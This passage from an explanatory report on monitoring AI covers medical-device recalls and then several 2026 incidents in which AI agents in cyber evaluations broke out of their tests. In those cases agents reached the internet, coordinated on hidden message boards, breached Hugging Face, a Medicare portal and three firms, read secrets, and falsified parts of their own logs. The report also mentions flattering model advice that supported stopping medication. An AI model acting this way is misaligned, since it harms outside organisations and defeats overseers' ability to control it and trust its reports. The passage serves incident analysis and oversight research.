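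A hospital can learn very little even from a reported study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those included details of the study's design. Two gave results by age group and one by sex. A hospital with many elderly patients could not have learned from most of them whether the device would work for its patients.

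A low recall rate could mean that 95 percent of AI devices work well, or that nobody is checking them closely enough to find the problems. Ren and colleagues measured the time to a recall and did not count injured patients, so their study doesn't show how many recalls came before anyone was hurt.

### Linking monitoring to patients' health

To find out whether monitoring protects patients, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes in hospitals that monitor their models with outcomes in similar hospitals that don't. A trial of a sepsis model would not answer this. Better outcomes in hospitals that used the model would be evidence that the model helps, but they wouldn't show how much checking it every month helps, if at all.

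Many health organisations are still at an earlier stage. *AI Monitoring*, a summary of discussions among health care leaders at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, starts from the question of how a health system can know whether its AI is "actually working". The American Heart Association's article *How should we think about monitoring the effect of AI-based tools* quotes the association's scientific statement that AI tools for heart disease "have yet to improve patient outcomes at scale". If a tool has little measurable benefit, it is hard to measure how much of that benefit monitoring preserves.

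Counting the hospitals that test their models locally would not be enough either. The count could include both hospitals that tested a model only once, when they installed it, and hospitals that check every month, but only the monthly checks would detect drift.

The size of a proper trial depends on how common the harm is. Suppose AI faults seriously harm two patients a year in an average hospital, and monitoring halves this. With the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power as in the earlier coding example, the trial needs about 7.85 × (2 + 1) / (2 − 1)², or 24 hospitals in each group for a year. If the faults harm one patient per hospital every 50 years, it needs about 2,400 in each group, and the two groups together would include most of the hospitals in the United States. The formula assumes hospitals are otherwise alike, so the real numbers would be higher.

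For rare harms, researchers would do better to measure detection lag. They could plant the same harmless faults in the test systems of 40 hospitals, give half of them a new monitoring method, and compare how long each group takes to respond. The new method probably can't make patients safer without shortening the lag, though a shorter lag would not prove that they are safer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

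In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Several were taking tests of hacking ability, which the companies run to decide what safeguards a model needs, so health checks caused some of the harm. None of the agents was serving a customer. The companies have since published enough dates to work out when someone could have stopped the intrusions.

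The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and came from agents taking a test called ExploitGym. Some of the usual safeguards were switched off so that OpenAI could measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents on the internet when they should have been offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on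 call decided the test could continue.

That decision is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Suspicious network activity is normal there, and engineers who stopped the test at every such alert would never finish it. But the message board was not part of the test. Agents were communicating when they should have been unable to, and this deserved attention whatever the task was.

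OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service. Its engineers took the service offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

OpenAI detected the problem early and responded, but the response lasted about a day. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Yet a team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the incident. The leaders seem to have treated the episode as a set of software weaknesses to repair, when the larger problem was that the agents kept looking for new ones.

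Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests that began on 8 July. Pausing all such tests until someone understood the message board probably would have prevented it. A response in May could have done more, because the research model's agents had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were open to them, and OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them.

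Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the language model it uses to triage security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

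Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Other companies could prepare for this problem. Hugging Face switched to an open model running on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It read about the intrusion in Hugging Face's public announcement of 16 July, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged agents inside its own systems. The following day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

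OpenAI therefore took nine days to detect the attack, or about eight weeks counting from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. It was faster to disclose, telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later.

The nine days gave the agents time to do more damage. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents kept working inside OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Containment took longer than detection. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and it found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

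At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers appears small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the hacking tests. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

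### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, which makes it risky for monitors to rely on agents' own logs.

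The dates of the earlier warnings come from OpenAI. The outside report does not confirm what the company knew or when, because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. The dates are fairly credible because they reflect badly on OpenAI, but the company could have had other warnings that it has not found or published.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of letting the tests continue despite knowing about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's own timeline supports this accusation for some of its staff. An inquiry would have to establish whether anyone with the authority to stop the whole programme also knew.

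OpenAI later said that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, and that it had found no evidence of broader effects there. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, a Reuters story, adds that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate. The full extent of the incident may still be unknown.

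### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

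Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs. Detection therefore took up to 54 days.

OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. It used an address where the public can report security flaws, and agency staff read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

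The email may have looked less urgent than it was because its wording resembled an ordinary tip from a security researcher. It stated that an OpenAI model had "identified" a way to make the server carry out instructions. The agent had already used the flaw to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

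The wait for the email could itself have caused harm. The agent does not appear to have kept its access, but the flaw remained, and someone else could have found and used it. OpenAI may have needed time to check what the agent had done, particularly if its review had turned up many other cases. But a short warning in August would have let Services Australia take the portal offline while OpenAI finished checking.

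### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from or through an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models believed they were still in a simulation.

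The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended its hacking tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It therefore took between 12 and 17 weeks to detect the first incident. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, three or four days after det
ecting the incidents. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

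The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic searched for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline, and it found all three incidents within about two days. If each incident was confined to a single run, a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one.

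Anthropic could have run the same search in April, because the records already existed and an agent on the internet during an offline test is clearly a fault, whatever the model intended. A weekly search would have cut the lag from months to a week at most. Nobody seems to have thought of searching until another company had an incident, which is a good reason to publish such incidents quickly. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its three cases within days.

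| Incident | First access | Developer recognised it | Developer told those affected | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 12–17 weeks for the earliest | 3–4 days |

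### Who noticed first

The last table adds the main cases from earlier sections. If a system was faulty from the beginning, the lag starts at its release. Where a company has not published when it recognised a failure, the table uses the date of the first repair, so the lag shown is an upper limit.

A check stopped the problem before it affected anyone outside the company in only one of the nine cases, the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Problems caught early seldom become public, so the table is better evidence of how failures get past checks than of how often checks succeed. In the Hugging Face and Tumbler Ridge cases, people inside OpenAI had seen a warning and decided that it did not call for stronger action, so a more sensitive detector would probably have changed little. In the Medicare case and in Anthropic's tests, the evidence was in the company's own records for weeks before anyone searched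 them.

| Case | Who noticed first | Lag | Harm before containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI and users, soon after release | About 3 days | Flattery and bad advice, including support for stopping medication |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, in tests before release | None after release | None to the public |
| Anthropic's server faults, 2025 | Users | Up to 30 days for the routing error | Worse answers; about 30% of Claude Code users had a message go to the wrong type of server |
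| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Users | Up to 15 days for the caching bug | Forgetful, repetitive answers and wasted usage limits |
| Epic sepsis model, released 2018 | Outside researchers | About 3 years until the Michigan study appeared | Missed cases and many false alerts; injuries unknown |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025–26 | OpenAI's software | Unknown; OpenAI banned the account more than 7 months before the attack but did not call the police | Eight people killed; a referral might not have prevented it |
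| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face noticed the attack | 9 days for OpenAI, about 2 for Hugging Face | Code run on 41 servers, stolen credentials, four private code repositories copied |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days | Non-public files read; no evidence of access to patients' records |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic, in a later review, though one victim had apparently noticed something | 12–17 weeks for the earliest | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems |
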